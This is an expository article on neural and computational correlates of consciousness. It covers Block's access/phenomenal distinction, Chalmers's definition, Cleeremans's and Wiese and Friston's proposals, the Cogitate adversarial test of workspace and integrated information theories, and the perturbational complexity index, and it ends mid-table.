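# Computational correlates of consciousness and the requirement of intrinsic realization

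## What a correlate of consciousness is, and what it means to compute

A neural correlate of consciousness is brain activity that accompanies conscious experience. For example, certain cells fire when a person sees a face and stop firing when the face is in front of the person's eyes but not consciously seen. A computational correlate of consciousness is a kind of information processing that accompanies conscious experience. Because it is a kind of processing rather than a piece of tissue, something other than a brain might also carry it out.

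The modern search for neural correlates dates from 1990, when Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that cells in the visual cortex firing in step, roughly 40 to 70 times a second, underlie visual awareness. Researchers have since proposed many other candidates without reaching agreement. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of studies up to 2025 that used electrodes inside the human skull, describes the search as unresolved. Researchers still disagree about whether the correlates include the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to Mudrik et al. (2025), the field is gradually moving from searching for correlates to developing theories. Such a theory might draw on computation. In *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, Wiese and Friston (2021) argue that computational correlates, a notion they take from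 the psychologist Axel Cleeremans and others, could help explain why some kinds of brain activity go with experience and others do not.

### Experience and access

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes two meanings of "conscious" that people often confuse. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with having a toothache or smelling coffee. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity and that one can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of these because he wants the notion to cover chimpanzees. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, points out that "poised" here means "disposed". The content need not be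 in use, so long as the system would use it if the occasion arose.

Blindsight shows why one might want two concepts. Patients with damage to the primary visual cortex often have a blind area in their field of view. If an experimenter flashes a line there, they say they saw nothing, but some of them can reliably guess whether it was vertical or horizontal when made to choose. The information is in the brain, but the patient cannot reason from it and, as far as anyone can tell, does not experience it. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so that he suddenly knows there is an X in the blind area without any visual experience of it. That would be access without experience, though Block knows of no actual case. His example of the reverse, experience without access, is a pneumatic drill. Deep in conversation, you realize at noon that a drill has been running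 outside for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise all along and gained access to it at noon. One can doubt this reading, because asking you before noon whether you heard the drill would have drawn your attention to it.

A state is access-conscious because of what it does in a system, so it is easy to see how a computation could account for access. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness. Block holds that it is distinct from every functional property, including those definable by a computer program. He concedes that this is controversial, and that anyone who wants to reduce experience to something else should look first at access.

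### Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate

Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, defines a neural correlate of phenomenal consciousness as a minimal neural system, N, whose states map onto states of consciousness. On this definition, a given state of N is sufficient, under conditions C, for the subject to be in the matching conscious state. The conscious states may be coarse, such as being awake or dreaming, or as fine as the experience of horizontal stripes. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, criticizes the definition but describes it as widely accepted.

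In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, such as horizontal stripes to the left and vertical stripes to the right. One picture dominates what the viewer sees for several seconds, then the other does, and they keep alternating while the input to the eyes stays the same. Leopold and Logothetis, in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry* (1996), recorded from single cells in monkeys during these alternations. In these experiments and later ones from the same group, the monkeys signalled which picture they saw. About 20% of cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to handle visual signals, changed their firing with the picture the monkey reported, compared with about 90% in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), much further along the visual pathway.

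Suppose, on this evidence, that IT is the neural correlate of what the monkey sees. To say that its states are *sufficient* is to say that whenever IT is in its "horizontal" state, the monkey sees horizontal stripes. The monkey might also see them when IT is in a different state. Chalmers deliberately doesn't require a correlate to be necessary, because two separate systems might each be enough for pain without always being active together, and both would count as correlates. Morales and Lau (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, give further reasons not to require necessity. Brains rewire themselves after damage, they have backup mechanisms, and octopuses may have evolved a different way of producing experience from ours. The sufficiency is a matter of natural law. Chalmers thinks one can coherently imagine any physical process occurring without experience, and he does not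 count this against a correlate.

A whole brain is also sufficient, but naming it as the correlate would tell us nothing. The definition therefore requires N to be *minimal*, meaning that no proper part of N is sufficient by itself. If IT is sufficient, then IT together with V1 is also sufficient, but V1 is unnecessary, so the definition excludes it. If many small groups of cells redundantly carry the same content and their activity always varies together, each group would qualify as a correlate on its own. Chalmers suggests treating all of them together as one correlate.

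*Conditions C* specify the range of cases over which the match has to hold. Chalmers observes that a range is needed because a correlation in a single case makes no sense. The range cannot include every possible case, because almost nobody would expect an experience of stripes if IT were cut out, put in a jar and driven into its "horizontal" state. Everyday cases alone would be too few. When both eyes look at the same scene, the retina, V1 and IT all vary together, because each drives the next, so the retina would count as a correlate of vision. Rivalry is useful because it makes their activity differ. Chalmers therefore settles on a normally working brain, allowing unusual inputs and limited direct stimulation but excluding lesions and other changes of architecture. He excludes lesions because a cut just downstream of N might abolish the experience and leave N as active as before, and almost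 any candidate would fail that test. The restriction is a limitation when one would like to know whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, because, as Wiese and Friston remark, the absence of a merely sufficient correlate cannot settle it.

Later work on rivalry has complicated the picture of IT. A monkey that reports what it sees must also decide and move, so the cells may have followed the report rather than what the monkey saw. Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived...*, removed the need for a report. They showed a face to one eye and an object to the other, each with its own jumping dot, and used the dot a monkey followed to infer which picture it was seeing. Of the cells that responded differently to faces and objects, 57% in one part of IT and 73% in another still changed their activity with the picture seen.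 But the experimenters could also use the same cells to identify the picture the monkey was *not* seeing. They concluded that the correlate within IT is a pattern across a population of cells, not a special set of cells that mirrors experience. This makes it natural to ask what the tissue encodes and does, as well as where it is, and answering that requires some idea of what it means to compute.

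### A machine for odd and even

A simple example is a machine that receives either a 1 or a 0 at each tick of a clock, then reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It can do this without counting, using only two internal conditions, or *states*, called E and O. The machine starts in E. A 1 switches it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is.

| Present state | Input | Next state | Output |
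|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | E | "even" |
| E | 1 | O | "odd" |
| O | 0 | O | "odd" |
| O | 1 | E | "even" |

Each row is a *transition*, which gives the machine's next state and *output* for a particular state and *input*. Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, the machine goes through states O, O and E, and outputs "odd", "odd", "even". If we write 0 for E and 1 for O, the table reduces to one rule, that the next state is the present state plus the input, minus 2 if the sum is 2. The state holds everything about the machine's past that still affects its future. For example, the machine is in the same state after a single 1 as after three, so its later behavior doesn't depend on which it received.

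The table leaves out what the machine is made of. An electrician could build it from a relay that switches over with every pulse of current and lights a lamp in one of its two positions. Some rain gauges have a small bucket at each end of a seesaw, and each measure of water fills the upper bucket and tips the seesaw the other way. With a flag added at one end, such a gauge would be the same machine, with water in place of current. Different materials can carry out the same pattern of states and transitions, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*.

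Block uses a similar pair, a hydraulic computer and an electrical one of the same design, to argue that water may play a role in the first even though the second works without it. He suggests that phenomenal consciousness might be like the water. If he is right, experience depends on how our brains happen to carry out the computation, and another machine could follow the same table without having experience. If instead the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, any machine that follows the right table has experience, whatever it is made of, though that table would be vastly larger than this one.

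An *intervention* sets some part of a system from outside, to see what changes as a result. After the inputs 1, 0, 1 the relay is in position E. If you push it to O by hand and then send another 1, the lamp signals "even", where an untouched machine would have signalled "odd", and every later report is reversed too. If you unscrew the lamp instead, the reports stop but the relay keeps switching, and the reports are correct again once you put the lamp back. As long as nobody interferes, the lamp and relay always match, so watching them can't show you which one holds the machine's memory. Brain researchers face the same difficulty. One of their tools is transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull. Morales and Lau describe how it can produce a reversible "virtual lesion", though they add that its workings are poorly understood and that experimenters can control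 its effects only coarsely.

A *counterfactual* is a fact about what a system would have done in circumstances that did not occur. The machine received 1, 0, 1 and reported "odd", "odd", "even". Had the third input been a 0, it would have reported "odd" a third time. A strip of paper printed with "odd", "odd", "even" and pulled past a window, one word per tick, would show the same words as the machine did. But the strip would show "even" at the third tick whatever the input was, so nobody would say that it was keeping track of anything. Both definitions above rely on counterfactuals. A content is poised for use if the system *would* use it, and a brain state is sufficient for an experience only if the two go together across a range of cases, including ones that no experimenter has yet produced.

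### Money and mass

The philosopher John Searle built much of his 1995 book on social reality around the difference between intrinsic and *observer-relative* features. An intrinsic feature belongs to a thing in itself, and TheCollector's *Understanding John Searle's Construction of Social Reality* gives mass as an example. A banknote's status as money is observer-relative because it depends on people treating the note in a certain way. According to Tieffenbach's summary of Searle, money, kings, universities and frontiers would not exist if we did not believe that they did.

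Observer-relative facts are still facts. Times Higher Education's *To know for a fact* (1995), a review of Searle's book, points out that the notes in your pocket are not money merely in your opinion. You can buy things with them, and anyone who takes them for something else is mistaken. But no physical property of the paper makes them money, and they would stop being money if everyone stopped accepting them, even if the paper stayed the same.

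The relay has two positions, and a pulse moves it from one to the other. It would still work this way if there were no people, just as it would still have the same mass. The lit lamp means "odd" only by convention, and its users could equally agree that it means "even". In many stairwells, a relay of this type switches the light each time somebody presses a button. It goes through the same transitions, although the people pressing the button aren't thinking about odd and even numbers. One can say that this relay computes whether the number of presses is odd, or that it doesn't, and for a stairwell light the choice hardly matters.

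The relay raised the question of whether a computation is a fact about the system, like its mass, or about our description of it. The answer matters more if some computation goes with consciousness. Wiese and Friston want to distinguish systems that merely simulate conscious beings from systems that are conscious "in and of themselves", and nobody can do this by computation alone without knowing what makes a computation a system's own. Philosophers who think this question has an answer look for what one may call intrinsic realization, in which the computation's states are real, causally effective distinctions in the system rather than groupings an observer chose.

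## How computational correlates differ from neural ones

Researchers were modeling the computations that go with consciousness before the name "computational correlate" caught on. Mathis and Mozer (1994), in *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, asked how people process the same information differently when they are conscious of it and when they are not. They left subjective experience aside because they doubted science could investigate it. They proposed that information becomes conscious when it persists.

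Mathis and Mozer picture the mind as a set of modules, each with its own function, such as recognizing written words. A module first produces a quick, often inaccurate output. A slower "cleanup" process then pulls that output toward one that other modules can use, where it stays as long as the input is steady. The cleanup has no information about which answer is right and only turns a blurred output into a definite one. On their account, if the output lasts long enough, its content is conscious, whichever module produced it. They did not commit to a minimum duration.

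To find out whether persistence is useful, Mathis and Mozer trained a network to add two-digit numbers in three steps. Given 48 + 62, it had to produce a 0 and carry 1, then produce a 1 and carry 1, then produce the last 1 of 110. The network held each partial result for a while before computing the next. Mathis and Mozer compare this to a person doing the sum, who is aware of each partial result but not of how it came about. Networks with cleanup solved more of the problems they had not trained on, because small errors no longer built up from step to step. In another simulation, one module fed its output to a second. An output held for 50 time steps moved the second module into a new state, but the same output held for 30 steps did not, and neither did a blend of two outputs. Persistent, definite states therefore had more influence on the rest of the system, much as states that are access-conscious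 in Block's sense do.

In *Computational correlates of consciousness*, Cleeremans (2005) describes how he, Anthony Atkinson and Michael Thomas sorted such proposals in 2000 using two questions. The first is whether consciousness needs a specialized system or could occur in any system with the right properties. The second is whether it depends on properties of representations, the internal states that stand for things, or on the processes that act on them. According to the persistence theory, consciousness needs no specialized system and depends on a property of representations. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues instead proposed a "neural workspace", a specialized network of long-distance connections through which many processes can share information. Cleeremans warns that the categories overlap, since many processes work by making representations more stable. He also objects to equating consciousness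 with stability alone, because many physical systems would then be conscious to some degree.

In his 2005 paper, he turned these scattered models into a proposed research program. Alongside the search for neural correlates, he wanted researchers to study how the computations that go with awareness differ from those that don't. According to Wiese and Friston, he took the term "computational correlates" from a 1996 paper by Mathis and Mozer.

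The computer scientist James Reggia and his colleagues have since looked for computational correlates in higher cognition. In *Modeling Working Memory To Identify Computational Correlates of Consciousness*, Reggia, Katz and Davis (2019) studied working memory, the short-term store that holds a phone number while one dials it. *Humanoid Cognitive Robots That Learn by Imitating* connects this work with the "computational explanatory gap", an idea Reggia and colleagues put forward in 2014. The gap is our poor understanding of how planning and reasoning arise from the simple operations of neurons, or of artificial units that imitate them. It lies between two levels of computation, so it is separate from the question of why computation should come with experience. But people are conscious of much of their planning and very little of how they keep their balance. If researchers could describe both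 processes in the same neural terms, they could compare them and look for mechanisms that only conscious thought uses.

### Quality of representation and meta-representation

Cleeremans holds that the main function of consciousness is to give an agent flexible control over its behavior, and he proposes two principles with that function in mind. One is *quality of representation*, which combines a representation's stability, strength and distinctiveness.

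Stability is how long a representation stays active. A word flashed on a screen too briefly to notice leaves only a faint, short-lived trace, though the trace can still affect how a person responds to the next word. Strength depends on how many processing units take part in a representation and how active they are. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a printed word. This is hard when the word "green" is in red ink, because reading uses a stronger pathway than color naming. Distinctiveness is how little a representation overlaps with those of similar things. Cleeremans gives the example of a dog called Brutus. Your memory that Brutus bit you yesterday belongs to one event, while your knowledge that dogs are mammals applies to every dog. He suggests that the memory of the bite is, in a sense, more explicit and easier to access.

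Quality comes in degrees, and Cleeremans considers it necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. A strong pattern of activity can fail to reach awareness if the person isn't attending, and he counts blindsight as a similar case. An artificial network that has learned to detect faces may have a stable internal state for "face", but nothing else in the network registers that it is in this state. In a phrase he borrows from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith, the knowledge is *in* the network without being knowledge *for* the network.

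His other principle, *meta-representation*, is meant to supply what such a network lacks. A representation becomes available to consciousness to the extent that further systems represent it. When you look at a yellow flower, your brain might represent yellow, that the flower is yellow, or that you *know* the flower is yellow. Only the last is about your own state. The principle is close to "higher-order thought" theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in it.

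The two principles allow knowledge to be unconscious in several ways. Some knowledge lies in the strength of the connections between units, and since it is never a pattern of activity, it can't become conscious directly. Other knowledge is a pattern of activity, but one that is too weak or that no other system represents. Some representations are so strong that they take effect even when one doesn't want them to, as with reading. Cleeremans doubts that these are truly unconscious, because attention can bring them back into awareness.

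Cleeremans suggests a "forward model" as a possible mechanism. It pairs a network that chooses actions with a second network that predicts what the senses will pick up as a result. To predict well, the second network has to model its surroundings and the effects of its own actions. It can then simulate an action without performing it by taking its own predictions as input. If its surroundings include other agents, it will come to model them as well, and Cleeremans speculates that a representation of oneself might develop from this.

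### Tissue, explanation and unfamiliar minds

If engineers replaced the cells of a neural correlate with electronic parts that went through the same states and transitions, they would remove the neural correlate but preserve the computational one. Conversely, the same patch of cortex might carry out different computations when a person is awake and when they are under anesthesia, and then we couldn't tell what had changed just by naming the patch.

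The two also differ in what they explain. Suppose that IT is the neural correlate of what a monkey sees. We would know which cells to record from, but not why seeing accompanies activity in these cells and not in equally active ones in V1. If IT's states also turned out to last longer and to be represented by other areas, we would have part of an explanation, since such states are well suited to planning and correcting mistakes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has called for "explanatory correlates", processes that account for some general feature of experience as well as accompanying it. For example, an experience is unified, so that you see a red ball and not redness and roundness separately, yet it also differs from countless other experiences you could have had. A mechanism that combined information while keeping its parts distinct would help to explain this. Wiese and Friston look to computational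 correlates for such explanations.

Octopuses have no visual cortex, so a correlate defined by the primate visual cortex doesn't apply to them. A computational correlate might, because researchers can still ask whether an octopus has stable, strong representations that other parts of its nervous system represent in turn. But they would have to show that the animal really carries out the computation. And the more general the description, the more systems will fit it, including some that hardly anyone thinks are conscious.

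### Three challenges to neural correlates

Wiese and Friston raise three difficulties for Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate. They want to show what computational correlates could add to the definition, not to reject it.

Consciousness may depend less on the states of particular regions than on how activity unfolds across the whole brain. Studies that compare wakefulness with deep sleep or anesthesia have found differences of this kind, and some theorists hold that only a sequence of states, never a single one, can correspond to an experience. This is a problem for neural correlates, because naming the whole brain as the correlate would tell us little. Computational correlates avoid it, because a computation can be informative whether it involves the entire brain or a small part of it. But the advantage is modest, because one can also repair the neural definition. Wiese and Friston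 themselves want to define neural correlates by how activity changes instead of by momentary states. Kleiner (2025), in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, sketches how this could work. The system is all the cells over which a pattern of activity extends, and one system counts as smaller than another if the other contains it, so it still makes sense to ask which is minimal.

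Another difficulty is that the definition requires only a mapping between brain states and conscious states. A mapping can be completely reliable and still seem arbitrary, like a dictionary between two unrelated languages. Chalmers suggested a remedy within neuroscience, matching the relations between states as well. If orange looks more like red than like green, the brain state for orange should be closer to the one for red. Researchers could then predict the experience that goes with a brain state they had never seen before. Wiese and Friston think that computation offers a further remedy, because it shows what the brain activity does. This works for capacities. If a certain kind of activity keeps information available long enough to plan with, that explains why people who have the activity can plan. It works less well for the experience itself, which isn't part of the description of the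 capacity.

The last difficulty is that Chalmers's definition covers only normally working brains, and some of the most pressing cases lie outside it. Tim Bayne and colleagues use the term "islands of awareness" for consciousness that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement. Nobody knows whether any exist, but there are three candidates. Researchers have kept pig brains going outside the skull and observed spontaneous activity at their synapses. In severe cases of epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect one hemisphere from the rest of the brain and leave only its blood supply intact. Laboratories also grow cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue.

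None of these systems can report anything, so it would help to have a test for consciousness that depends only on what happens inside them. A computational correlate could provide one, but many of the proposed correlates involve perceiving and acting. A forward model, for instance, can't start learning until the system acts, and an organoid in a dish has never acted. Bayne and colleagues propose measuring the complexity of the tissue's activity, because in many studies this has been a good guide to whether a person is conscious. Wiese and Friston reply that such a measure may be useful but is not yet a computational correlate.

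### What activity is like and what it encodes

Their reason comes from Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical account of systems that persist and remain distinct from their surroundings. According to the principle, one can describe such a system as estimating the causes of its sensory input and revising the estimates as the input changes. On average, its estimates minimize variational free energy, which equals *complexity* minus *accuracy*. Complexity is how far an estimate has moved from what the system assumed beforehand, and accuracy is how well the estimate accounts for the input.

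Suppose you are indoors and think there is a 20% chance of rain outside at that moment. Then you hear drumming on the roof, which you would expect with 80% probability if it were raining and 10% if it weren't. Let *p* be the probability of each kind of weather before the sound, *q* your estimate after it, and *L* the probability of the sound in that weather. Complexity is the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*) over the two kinds of weather, and accuracy is the sum of *q* ln *L*.

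| New estimate that it is raining | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0 | −1.89 | 1.89 |
| 67% | 0.51 | −0.92 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 1.61 | −0.22 | 1.83 |

If you ignore the sound, you explain it badly, but if you become certain, you explain it well and change your belief a lot because of one noise. Free energy is lowest at a probability of two in three, which is also the answer that the rules of probability give.

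Suppose a group of cells encodes this estimate in its average firing rate, from 0 spikes a second for "certainly dry" to 100 for "certainly raining". A rate of 67 spikes a second then encodes a 67% probability that it is raining. This probability is different from how often the cells fire at that rate, which one could measure by recording from them for a long time without knowing that they had anything to do with the weather. Wiese and Friston count the statistics of the firing as neural and the probabilities it encodes as computational.

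The usual complexity measures are neural rather than computational. Many of them use the Lempel-Ziv method, which turns a recording into a string of symbols and measures how compressible it is. A regular rhythm compresses well and scores low, while varied activity scores high. Suppose 67 spikes a second means a 67% chance of rain in one group of cells and a 33% chance in another. Recordings from the two groups could be identical and so get the same score, even though the groups encode different beliefs about the weather.

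Wiese and Friston suggest measuring instead how far the encoded estimate travels. Their measure gives more weight to changes near certainty. For a choice between two possibilities, going from 50% to 60% is a distance of about 0.20, and going from 89% to 99% is about 0.48. They offer this as a direction for research.

The classification depends on their view that computing, in the relevant sense, means making inferences about the outside world. But the odd-and-even machine computes by following its table, and the table contains no encoded probabilities. If following such a table counts as computing, some measures of how a system moves between its states might also count as computational. The classification is also awkward for Cleeremans's principles, because strength, the number of active units and how active they are, describes the firing and not what it encodes. By this standard, strength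 looks like a neural property.

The measures and the principle also appear to conflict, because conscious brains score high on complexity, yet the principle has systems keeping complexity low. Wiese and Friston answer that a system minimizes complexity minus accuracy. In the rain example, going from 20% to 67% raises complexity but lowers free energy, because accuracy improves by more. A brain that accounts well for a complicated world therefore needs complicated estimates. When it is cut off from input, as it largely is during dreams, it has nothing new to account for and tends to simplify its model, but the model still reflects everything it has met before. This reasoning fits a disconnected hemisphere that once received signals from the eyes and ears, but it fits an organoid much less well, because an organoid has never had a world to account for.

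### Necessary, sufficient or both

Cleeremans looked for what separates conscious from unconscious processing. Wiese and Friston think this asks too much, and that we should expect computational correlates to be only necessary conditions for consciousness. They argue from simple organisms, such as a single cell. The cell persists and has a boundary, so the free energy principle applies to it, and its inner states can be described as encoding estimates of its surroundings. Only an average over many of its parts can carry such an estimate, which gives the cell's representations "strength". Under a common mathematical assumption, minimizing free energy amounts to minimizing prediction errors. A prediction error indicates that an estimate is wrong, so it is about the estimate and counts as a meta-representation. The cell thus satisfies at least part of both principles, and unless it is conscious,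 these features are not sufficient for consciousness. Wiese and Friston add that Reggia and colleagues observed in 2016 that many systems without consciousness fit proposed correlates.

The argument covers strength and meta-representation but not stability or distinctiveness, so a defender of the original principles could rely more on those two. They could also deny that an error signal in a cell is what Cleeremans meant by further systems of representation. Wiese and Friston acknowledge the related objection that we merely describe such simple systems *as if* they represented something.

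Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the features are not sufficient for consciousness. Whether they are necessary is harder to settle. We can study consciousness in humans and, less directly, in some other animals, but a very different conscious being might lack a feature that all of them share. If the free energy principle is true, minimizing free energy is necessary, since every system that persists does it. But Wiese and Friston admit that this makes the condition trivial, so it can't be used to rule out any of these systems. They hope to find more demanding conditions by modeling capacities that go with consciousness, such as working memory and complex forms of learning, and seeing which mechanisms the models share.

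Necessary conditions are useful because failing to meet even one rules out consciousness. If consciousness requires a certain computation and an organoid doesn't carry it out, the organoid isn't conscious. Fink had already made this point about neural correlates. He proposed looking for features common to all the different brain states that are each sufficient for the same experience. If those features were computational, they might apply to animals and machines as well. Someone comparing seen and unseen pictures in healthy volunteers already knows that the volunteers are conscious, so a computation that is sufficient for seeing the picture would be more helpful.

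Other researchers keep closer to sufficiency. Reggia and colleagues identify correlates with mechanisms that are critically needed for their model of working memory and that distinguish it from other neural networks. Wiese and Friston quote them in support of necessary conditions, but the requirement that the mechanisms distinguish the model from other networks is closer to Cleeremans's search for a difference. Kleiner points out that the logic of Chalmers's definition doesn't depend on neurons. Any notion of computation comes with systems and states, so one can look for a minimal computational system in the same way. He adds that no large research program yet looks for links between computation and consciousness independently of any theory of consciousness.

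### The hard problem

Chalmers's "hard problem" is the question of why any physical or computational process comes with experience at all. Computational correlates seem not to answer it. Even if persistent states are the conscious ones, one can still ask why it feels like anything for a state to persist. Most of those who developed the idea would agree. Mathis and Mozer set experience aside at the start, and Cleeremans says that most computational models aim to explain access. He concedes that such models are bound to fail if consciousness includes something no functional analysis can capture. Wiese and Friston accept that computational correlates don't address the hard problem directly, but they think a complete computational explanation would also have to account for why people believe there is such a problem.

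Neural correlates are open to the same complaint, so the complaint alone gives no reason to prefer them to computational ones. But Wiese and Friston describe a dilemma specific to computational explanations. An explanation of the behavior that goes with consciousness seems to explain only the behavior. An explanation of the processing inside explains experience only if that processing is enough for experience. If an unconscious computer could perform every computation that a conscious person performs, consciousness would depend on something besides computation, and no better understanding of the computations would fully explain it. The neural case can be different. If pain simply *is* the firing of certain cells, a full account of the firing would leave nothing out, though we might always find the identity puzzling.

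Wiese and Friston suggest that the right computations may be sufficient for at least some features of consciousness, provided that the physical system's own states, and not just those of something it simulates, stand in the right causal relations.

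## How the two kinds of correlate are searched for, and what has been found

Both searches usually start from a contrast. An experimenter sets up two situations that are as alike as possible, except that a person is conscious of something in only one of them, and looks for what else differs. Binocular rivalry and masking both provide such a contrast. In masking, a word that appears for 10 milliseconds and is immediately replaced by another pattern goes unseen, while the same word is easy to see if it stays for half a second. Researchers look for a neural correlate by comparing brain activity in the two cases, and for a computational one by building a model that can process the word in either way and checking whether it reproduces the differences in people's behavior.

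The contrast rarely isolates the experience itself. The extra brain activity may reflect a decision or a memory instead, as with the monkeys that reported what they saw in rivalry experiments. According to Mudrik et al., knowing only an experiment's methods is enough to predict which theory of consciousness it will support.

### Two theories and one experiment

To guard against this, the Cogitate Consortium had supporters of two rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analyzed the data.

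Global neuronal workspace theory grew out of the "neural workspace" of Dehaene and colleagues. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) begin by observing that most processing, in both brains and machines, is unconscious. But at any moment, a small part of the information becomes available throughout the system, so that a person can talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. The theory holds that consciousness arises from this global sharing, in which the prefrontal cortex plays a leading part. A burst of activity known as "ignition" marks the entry of new content. Integrated information theory instead identifies consciousness with the integrated cause-effect power that a physical system has upon itself. Its supporters expect to find this mainly at the back of the cortex, where nerve cells have dense local connections.

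*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. The researchers scanned 120 of them with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The researchers used a third of the usable fMRI and MEG recordings to tune their analysis, so the main results come from 73 people with fMRI, 65 with MEG and about 30 with electrodes.

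Participants watched faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and facing left, right or forward. In each block they looked for two targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters were irrelevant to the task. Activity that accompanies seeing, and not just doing the task, should also occur for these irrelevant images.

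| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| **What activity reveals** | Prefrontal activity should reveal what a person sees. It revealed the kind of picture but mostly not its orientation. | The back of the cortex should reveal it best, with nothing added by prefrontal activity. This held. |
| **How long activity lasts** | The prefrontal cortex should ignite when a picture appears and again when it vanishes. It did so only when the picture appeared. | Activity at the back should last as long as the picture. It did for the kind of picture but not for orientation. |
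| **Which areas act together** | Prefrontal and visual areas should briefly synchronize. They did on an exploratory measure but not on the agreed one. | Early and later visual areas should stay synchronized. They did not. |

The consortium trained "decoders", programs that learn to tell from brain recordings which picture a person is looking at. Decoders could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the cortex and about 70% of the time using prefrontal electrodes, compared with 50% for guessing. They could identify the direction a face was turned about 95% of the time using electrodes at the back, but did no better than guessing (33%) using prefrontal electrodes. With MEG, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35%, and even that may have come from signals leaking in from further back.

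Workspace theory's clearest failure came when a picture vanished. The participant's experience then changes from a face to a blank screen, so the workspace should update, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method could detect such pairs, because 10 electrodes in visual areas showed them, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared. Integrated information theory's main failure was that the predicted synchrony was missing. Support for its prediction about duration was also sparse, since activity at only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture stayed on the screen.

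Supporters of each theory have defended it. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace*, a reply on behalf of workspace theory, counts the ignition at onset as a success, especially since it occurred even for irrelevant pictures. It also objects that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not test the theory's central predictions, which concern how conscious and unconscious processing differ. The objection is fair, and Ferrante and colleagues agree that they were not trying to discover neural correlates. But it does not explain why there was no burst at offset, when the theory's supporters had agreed in advance that there should be one. The missing burst is also hard to attribute to a weak signal, because people saw the pictures clearly.

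Supporters of integrated information theory point out that only 12 electrodes lay in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the recordings may have missed the predicted synchrony. They add that the electrodes picked up synchrony at lower frequencies than predicted, but it was brief and mostly reflected both areas responding to the same picture at the same time. Denser recordings could help determine whether the predicted synchrony occurs, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the two theories in monkeys and mice.

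### Sending a pulse into the brain

Some brain-injured patients may be conscious but unable to follow instructions or move in response. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review, describes a way of assessing them without relying on their senses or muscles. An experimenter uses transcranial magnetic stimulation to deliver a magnetic pulse to the cortex and records the response with electrodes on the scalp. The *perturbational complexity index* measures how complex that response is.

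*Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes how the index is calculated. The experimenter records signals for 300 milliseconds after the pulse and estimates which parts of the cortex produced them. A statistical test then turns the result into a grid, with a row for each part of the cortex and a column for each moment. A cell holds a 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there at that moment and a 0 if it did not. The index is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of this grid, normalized so that different recordings are comparable.

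The grid compresses well if the pulse affects only the tissue beneath it, because nearly every entry is 0, and also if the pulse makes the whole cortex respond in unison, because the rows repeat one another. The index is high only when many areas respond differently from one another. Measuring the response to a pulse is more informative than watching the brain's spontaneous activity because, as *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* notes, similar patterns of activity can occur with and without consciousness.

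*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports a test on 24 patients with severe brain injuries. Twelve were in a minimally conscious state, meaning they showed slight but definite signs of awareness, and one had recently emerged from it. The other 11 were awake but showed no such signs. The researchers compared each patient's highest score across several stimulation sites with a cutoff that earlier work had validated on other people. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients (92%) scored above the cutoff, but with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

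Seven of the 11 unresponsive patients scored low, as one would expect if they were unconscious, but four scored high. These four may have a capacity for consciousness that their behavior doesn't reveal, or the index may be wrong about them. Nobody can say which, because the index is meant for patients whose behavior doesn't show whether they are conscious. Taking the highest of several scores also makes any patient more likely to score high. The index agrees well with the bedside diagnosis in patients who show signs of awareness, but its accuracy in patients who show none is unknown.

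### Models of seeing and not seeing

The early models of computational correlates are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the method works. Mathis and Mozer's 1996 paper *Conscious and Unconscious Perception* applied their persistence theory to experiments on people. They modeled word reading with a network that had 20 stable states, or *attractors*, each standing for a meaning, and a rest state that stood for no word. The cleanup process pulled the network's activity into a nearby attractor. They measured stability by how little the activity changed from one step to the next, and counted a word as consciously perceived if the activity settled anywhere except at rest.

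In one of the experiments, published in 1980, Marcel showed participants three words in a row, such as "river", "bank" and "water", and asked them to decide whether the last was a real word. In some trials the second word was visible for half a second, and in others a mask hid it after about 10 milliseconds. The table gives the average decision time. Mathis and Mozer timed their network in processing steps, and in the "unseen" trials they removed the second word after five steps.

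| Last word, after "river" and "bank" | People, "bank" seen | People, "bank" unseen | Network, "bank" seen | Network, "bank" unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
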